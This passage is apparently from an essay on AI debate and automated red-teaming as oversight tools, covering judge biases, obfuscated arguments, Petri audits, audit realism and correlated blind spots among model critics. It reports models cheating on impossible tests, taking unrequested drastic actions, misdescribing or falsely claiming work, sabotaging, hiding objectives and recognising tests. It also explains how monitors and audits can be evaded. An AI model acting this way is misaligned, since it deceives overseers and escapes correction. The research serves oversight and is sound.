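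The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, and had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to succeed. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's claims to read. A bad critic can therefore do harm by reducing how much the judge checks. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more, or whether both reflect more capable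 models. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later summary that adds mathematics problems, says that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge* suggested that a critic from the same model family as the judge may miss the same errors, so a critic from another company might produce different objections. In four of the paper's five main pairings, the critic and judge came from the same family, and in the fifth both were OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

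Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, and a single critique supplied most of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. Their Bob had learned to bluff in training, so Alice had more to rebut than she might against a critic without that training.

In an earlier experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could read and quote a story that the judge could not see, and debate improved the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a similar benefit from training models to debate about stories hidden from the judge. But Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the relevant passage, and that part doesn't show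 that the judge became better at weighing arguments.

### People as judges

Debate may also have to correct a judge who starts out wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 by models. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe a false claim about American policy on them in the 1970s.

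Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
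| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging, but many judges were still wrong. Their accuracy was 57.6%, and guessing would give 50%. The group that read debates also started about ten points lower than the group that heard a single advocate, so it had more room to improve. The 507 judgments cover five procedures, so each row for people in the table is based on far fewer judgments.

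Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers to related questions, but their data don't establish this. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be chance. They also point out that accuracy after a debate was almost the same on the original and related questions, but the uncertainty ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that the two are equal.

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and the small Gemma model ended up slightly below chance. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges new information, and the larger models already had most of the facts. The researchers also imitated biased judges by assigning some models true or false beliefs in their prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate made judges assigned true beliefs slightly more accurate and those assigned false beliefs slightly less accurate.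 Models don't reliably hold an assigned view, so this is weaker evidence about stubborn people than the experiment with human judges.

The problem of shared blind spots returned when judges worked in panels. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who had been right abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges who had been wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so outvoted judges who were wrong were more likely to switch than those who were right. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two differences. Human judges did best without discussion. When the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

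The debaters in this experiment had to argue the side they were given, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. This may matter, because an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), reports that models persuade judges better when they argue for what they already believe. Nemeth found that sincere dissenters had an advantage even when a devil's advocate used identical words, and a model that argues for its own view can also choose better words. This makes true answers more persuasive if models mostly believe true things, but it also makes any mistake they share more persuasive. The 2025 experiment used subjective questions, so it could not measure which side was right.

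Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers wrote a plain debate for each of four stories, then changed one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or early claims meant to anchor the reader's judgment. They did this equally often for the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had the altered speeches (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

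None of the four tricks had a significant effect when tested alone, though all four estimates were in the same direction. Liu and colleagues also kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of what a debater might gain by looking for effective tricks, which is what training rewards, and ordinary debates may be less distorted. The experiment also put debate at a disadvantage by changing one side's speeches and not the other's, so nobody could tell the judge that the jargon meant nothing. Irving and colleagues had relied on the opponent to do that. A debater accusing an innocent suspect gained from tricks the opponent could not respond to, much as an author gains from a critic who cannot interrupt.

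### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even an unbiased judge faces the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which the debater with the wrong answer makes a long, complicated case that the honest debater cannot refute briefly. People discovered this problem by playing the debate game themselves, in research at OpenAI in late 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The research was about getting correct answers from experts when the person evaluating them is not one. The debaters argued mainly about physics questions with surprising answers, and sometimes the dishonest side produced an argument of this kind.

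A dishonest debater might argue for a false conclusion in 100 steps that all look plausible, with only one that is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell where the mistake is, and challenging a step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The dishonest debater may not know where it is either, so even reading that debater's private reasoning might not help.

Adeimantus complained of this situation, in which small errors add up although nobody can point to one. The judge can't simply accept the complaint, because a dishonest debater would also say "one of these steps must be wrong" about a good proof.

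The prime-counting game avoids the difficulty only because Bob can work out which half of the range Alice has miscounted, which no real debater could do for a large enough range. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents games in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. But these games cover a narrower class of problems, and a follow-up, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reports that the natural ways of extending them run into obfuscated arguments again.

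*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, takes a different approach. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to find out which smaller claim is false. If one in 100 is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each one a probability of 99%, and the prover will struggle to show that any particular estimate is too low.

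The method works only for claims that are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee holds on average across many questions, not for each one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version with trained language models. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proposed a simpler successor in October. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must be lying about at least

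2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds that she listed. His chance of picking one she lied about is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten independent picks would catch her about 94% of the time, however many papers there are.

Suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single false entry would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can instead show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. To have a chance of winning, Alice must offer an argument that still holds if a few of its details are wrong.

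This saves more work when the claims have several layers. If Alice splits each claim into 99 parts and the debate goes three layers deep, checking everything means examining 99³, or 970,299, claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of following a lie down at each layer, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 4³, or 64, attempts on average. Li and colleagues also proved that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that it is best on every individual question, neither of which the 2025 method guaranteed.

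These proofs treat human judgment as a fixed source of answers to simple questions. They show that a debate can reach a conclusion that agrees with those answers, but not that the answers are right. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which systematic errors by the judge let dishonest debaters win. Li and colleagues also proved that, for this class of problems, no method that treats human judgment this way can do much better than theirs. Further progress will therefore have to come from studying how people judge.

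### Debates without an answer key

Researchers test debate on mathematics because they can compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues could therefore see that Alice's reward was rising while her accuracy fell. A forecast about AI in 2040 can't be checked yet, so a judge who favoured whichever debater sounded more cautious might reward the wrong side for fourteen years before anyone could prove it.

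We can still learn a good deal about such disputes from mathematics. If a critic learns to win by length or by inventing quotations when the answer is certain, it is unlikely to behave better when the answer is unknown. Failures in mathematics are therefore strong evidence against using the same rules for forecasts, but successes are weaker evidence that those rules will work. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk where no objective answer exists, and they call the move to such subjects the most important open question.

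Developers could detect some judge hacking without knowing the answers. Bob's victory on almost every problem was suspicious because, by other measures, Alice solved most of them correctly, and ordinary spot checks would have revealed the invented quotations. A subtle bias, such as a slight preference for the side with more numbers, would be harder to notice because the debates might look thorough and the winners plausible.

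Forecasts that come true or fail within months provide some known answers for checking a judge's decisions. Within three years of Patel's dialogue, for example, events had settled much of the dispute between his Believer and Skeptic about whether a shortage of data would stop progress. Someone could run debates on many short-term questions and count how often the judge picked the side that turned out to be right. But success on those questions would not show that a judge can assess claims about the next century.

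Disputes about AI also depend on many kinds of evidence, such as benchmark results, the speed of earlier technologies and the behaviour of firms, but debate follows one line of argument at a time. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine simply, as in addition, and are unsure about other cases. The rule against sensitive arguments would also matter here, because an author whose case for doom or prosperity depends on a long chain of claims would have to find independent support for it or lose.

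In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled with the available time and evidence. The debater must argue for this and not just assert it, or "nobody knows" would win every debate. This rule suits forecasting particularly well. Neither Patel's Believer nor his Skeptic tried this argument, though it may be correct for some questions about 2040.

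Debate training doesn't reward debaters for resembling real critics. Suppose Alice argues that AI will transform the economy within five years. Bob might start with Narayanan and Kapoor's case that institutions adapt slowly, then drop it for a complaint about electricity prices because the judge finds that more convincing. The complaint could be a good objection, but an author who answered it and claimed to have answered Narayanan and Kapoor would be making the same mistake as one who attributes a steelman to the wrong people.

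## Does red-teaming with model-generated critics inherit it too?

A red-teaming model's successes are easier to check than a debate critic's, because it has to make another model misbehave rather than persuade a judge that an answer is wrong. If a chatbot insults a user, anyone can read the insult in the transcript. When the red-teaming model finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may be safe or the search may have missed its faults. Readers have the same difficulty when an invented critic runs out of objections.

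In automated red-teaming, one model (the tester) writes a test conversation, the model under test (the target) responds, and another model scores the response. The results guide the next round, either because developers train the tester on them or because the tester receives them and writes conversations similar to those that worked.

### From single questions to whole audits

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this kind of red-teaming at DeepMind, which tested a chatbot built on the language model Gopher. Gopher itself wrote the test questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone, and produced half a million different ones. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers, more than 18,000. Perez and colleagues then used the questions that had drawn offensive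 answers to get more like them. One method put them in the question-writing model's prompt as examples, and another rewarded that model whenever the chatbot said something offensive.

Current tools carry on whole conversations. Anthropic has used Petri, which it released in October 2025, in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of something to test. An auditor model turns this into a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of the target model's tool calls, such as the contents of a file it tries to open. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other faults.

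The main argument for automation, which Anthropic made when it released Petri, is that there are too many possible behaviours for researchers to test by hand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seed instructions on each target with two different auditors, and three judges from different companies scored all 362 transcripts. The audits found that Grok 4 did things nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned, more often than any other model tested. This finding is much more specific than anything an invented critic is likely to say about AI and honesty.

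### Testers that repeat themselves

The most successful tester that Perez and colleagues trained got an offensive answer more than 40% of the time, over ten times the untrained tester's rate, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Because it kept exploiting the same weakness, a developer who fixed that weakness might learn little about the chatbot's others. Perez and colleagues could limit the repetition by penalising the tester for writing too differently from how it wrote before training. A stronger penalty produced more varied questions but fewer offensive answers.

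Later methods reward variety directly. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps a grid with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and stores the most effective prompt so far in each square. A new prompt replaces only a less effective one in the same square, so one successful trick can't fill the collection. Other methods give the tester a bonus for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Both approaches address the problem with "invisible", but each has a limit. The grid contains only the categories its designers thought of, and a tester may earn the novelty bonus by asking much the same thing in new words.

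Variety seems to help testers find hidden faults. Anthropic gave an investigating agent 13 sets of tools and had it look for problems in other models. The most effective tools overall used a helper model to write diverse prompts for the target model. But the agent often failed to benefit from tools that gave it accurate evidence, sometimes because it did not use them and sometimes because it drew the wrong conclusion.

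In Petri, much of the variety still comes from people. Anthropic added 70 seed instructions in version 2.0, including some about models colluding with each other, and says most of the work in writing them is listing possible behaviours and situations. It recommends reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues, which would also help someone inventing a critic.

### Can the target tell that it is a test?

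An auditor that plays a user has to pass something like Caplan's ideological Turing test, with a language model as the judge. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, paired transcripts of Petri audits with transcripts of real programming sessions and asked a model which looked more realistic. The model would pick a perfect imitation half the time. It picked the standard audits 4.6% of the time, and audits that used real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool descriptions and code 32.8% of the time.

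In these audits, the target had to fix a bug, and the auditor had told it not to change the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about equally often in the standard and the more realistic versions. This is mildly reassuring, but Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, and even the more realistic audits did not come close to making it that certain.

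Newer models are hard to fool into mistaking an audit for real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted four versions of each move. A copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy picked the version that looked most like real use. The table shows how often the target judged an audit more realistic than a real conversation.

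| Target | Standard audit | After criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The realistic audits also found different faults. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour consisted of drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The realistic audits never created such a situation, and GPT-5.5 raised concerns through normal channels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked worse in the realistic audits. It had refused obviously harmful requests, but often went along with harm that came up gradually or as part of routine work. Claude Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done work it had not done.

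An artificial tester can therefore make one model look too dangerous and another too safe. These results don't show that the targets behaved differently *because* they recognised the standard audits, since the revised audits also used subtler requests. But a developer who wants to know how a model will treat its users needs to test it with subtle requests, whatever caused the difference.

It is unclear how much the realism scores reveal. *Measuring eval awareness* warns that the measure is fragile, though it tested only two judges, both from Anthropic. Comparing two transcripts is also easier than noticing a test in the middle of a single conversation without being told to look for one. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the score as closer to an upper limit on how well targets recognise tests. They treat the suspicions that targets voice unprompted as a lower limit, because a model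 can notice a test without mentioning it.

Some scenarios look like tests no matter how carefully the auditor writes them. When Kissane and colleagues tested whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, the realism score stayed near zero even with real system prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar problem with ordinary chat, where more lifelike messages did not make whole audits more convincing, because the scenarios were still harmful and the conversations still developed unnaturally.

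For programming tasks, an add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software its real users use. According to Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, the auditor can then interact with the target only as a human user would. In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Dish raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's realism score from 9% to 21%, but most other models' scores rose by only one or two percentage points.

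Making audits more realistic also has drawbacks. When Anthropic made opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous in Petri 2.0, some targets missed them, so a model could score better by being inattentive. Ahlqvist and colleagues let a copy of the target help write the target's audit, which might let a scheming model steer the auditor away from its faults. They saw no sign of this but did not look into it closely.

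### When every critic misses the same flaw

A developer who doubts one tester can add more, but this helps only if they miss different things. Let c be the chance that a flaw lies in a shared blind spot, where every critic misses it. Let r be the chance that one critic misses any other flaw, and suppose that the critics miss these other flaws independently. If there are k critics, the chance that all of them miss a flaw is

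c + (1 − c)r^k.

If c = 0.2 and r = 0.125, each critic misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, or 30% of flaws. The next table compares groups of these critics with groups of fully independent critics who each miss 30%.

| Number of critics | All miss, with a shared blind spot | All miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 9% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.24% |

If all five model critics share a blind spot, the third, fourth and fifth find almost nothing that the first two missed. Adding a person whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs would reduce the share of flaws missed from 20% to about 10%, even if that person misses half of all flaws and is a worse tester than any one of the models.

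The critics' reports can't show how large the blind spot is. Suppose there are 100 flaws. Two of these critics find about 70 each, and about 61 of the flaws are on both lists. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Applied to the critics, the method gives

70 × 70 / 61 ≈ 80 flaws.

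The estimate allows for the flaws that both critics missed by chance but leaves out all 20 in the blind spot. A developer who trusted it would think the critics had found nearly every flaw.

To measure a shared blind spot, researchers need questions with known answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, the share was 5.2% in mathematics, 7.9% in programming and 12.7% in science. With so many models, r^k is close to zero, so these shares are rough estimates of c. They are lower than the 20% in the example, and they rest on few questions (only 17 in mathematics). At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, perhaps partly because one of 67 models will often guess right. Chen also proved that the correlations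 between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often all of them fail together.

Those correlations still show that models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Both papers relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, and neither established why better models make more similar mistakes.

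Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. If the choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm (0.75^20). The simulated figure was about 20%. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable, but the result has the same form as the formula, with a floor that extra firms did not remove.

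The similarity persists in recent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. (In the example with c = 0.2, the correlation between two critics' misses is 0.58.) Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, but adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the panel's value from about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the three leading judges were slightly more accurate by majority vote than the mixed panel of eleven, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

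One tester is enough to reveal a flaw, so testers' findings shouldn't be combined by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. A developer should therefore investigate a fault even if only one tester reports it. This is practical when the transcript makes the fault obvious, but harder when the report is one subtle complaint among hundreds of mistaken ones.

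People share blind spots too, though apparently smaller ones. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related and provided about as much information as two independent judges. The equivalent for human judges ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. In one dataset, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when fewer than 0.1% would be expected if their errors were independent. The difference between models and people is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

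All of this is only indirect evidence about red-teaming, because the models were answering questions, not looking for faults. A more direct worry is that the judge will miss faults that the tester finds. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better when both answered the questions in multiple-choice form. In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the tester, the chatbot and the model that checked for offensive replies were all versions of Gopher. Petri 2.0 improves on this by using judges from three companies, but the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that these judges are worth less than three independent opinions.

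### People and machines on the same systems

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated testers with people on the same set of challenges, and automation had the higher success rate on most of them. It did especially well where a tester had to search systematically, while people sometimes did better on challenges that needed creativity. However, each challenge had a fixed goal, so the results show how well testers reach a goal they are given, but not who would think of a new kind of failure.

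Perez and colleagues also tested their chatbot on 2,598 questions that paid adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. One of the reward-trained testers matched these questions in difficulty and variety, though the people had not written them with this chatbot in mind. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the reward-trained testers, so the automated questions more often showed the chatbot being offensive without provocation. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated testing complement each other.

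People have done better at working out what is wrong with a model as a whole. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its training data, did not. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an automated investigator later succeeded at the same task in 13% of its runs. If a developer ran the agent 20 times and the runs failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 94% (1 − 0.87^20). But runs of the same agent probably share blind spots, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report among about 17 wrong ones.

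The same work describes a red-teaming agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 faults that researchers had planted in test models. It also found a real oddity in Claude 4, the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards gratitude and mystical joy. Few people would have listed that as a possible fault, so an automated tester can find things its developers did not anticipate.

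The best results came from pairing a human auditor with an automated agent. In January 2026 Anthropic described a blind test with five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the other two models. The agent alone found only one of the three, and the auditor found the rest by reading transcripts. The test was fairly easy because Anthropic had not trained the models to hide their sabotage.

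### What rewarding the tester fixes

Of the three reasons invented critics fail, the reward best addresses the author's wish to win, as it does in debate training. But the company that runs the audit still chooses the scenarios and the judge, and decides what to publish. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs partly so people would see its results as neutral. That makes the tool more independent, but not a company's use of it, so outside reviewers such as METR are still useful.

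The reward does much less to correct for ignorance, because the search starts from scenarios that people thought of and uses a model that may share the target's blind spots. Rewarding success can also narrow the search, as the questions about being invisible showed. Novelty bonuses help reduce repetition, and using people or very different models helps with blind spots, but a developer who finds no flaws still can't know how many remain.

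The third reason, that the people represented can't reply, also applies here. A tester usually plays a user rather than a critic, so it doesn't misquote Marcus or Narayanan, but real users have no chance to object that nobody would talk like that. The target model may detect the imitation, but it has no reason to report it. Using real system prompts and software makes the imitation more realistic, and developers can compare it with records of how people use the model.

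A clean audit is also weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that good behaviour reveals an AI's goals. A model that usually recognises tests could behave well in them whatever its goals. An author who answers their doubt with audit results has to explain why the model would behave the same way when it detects no test.
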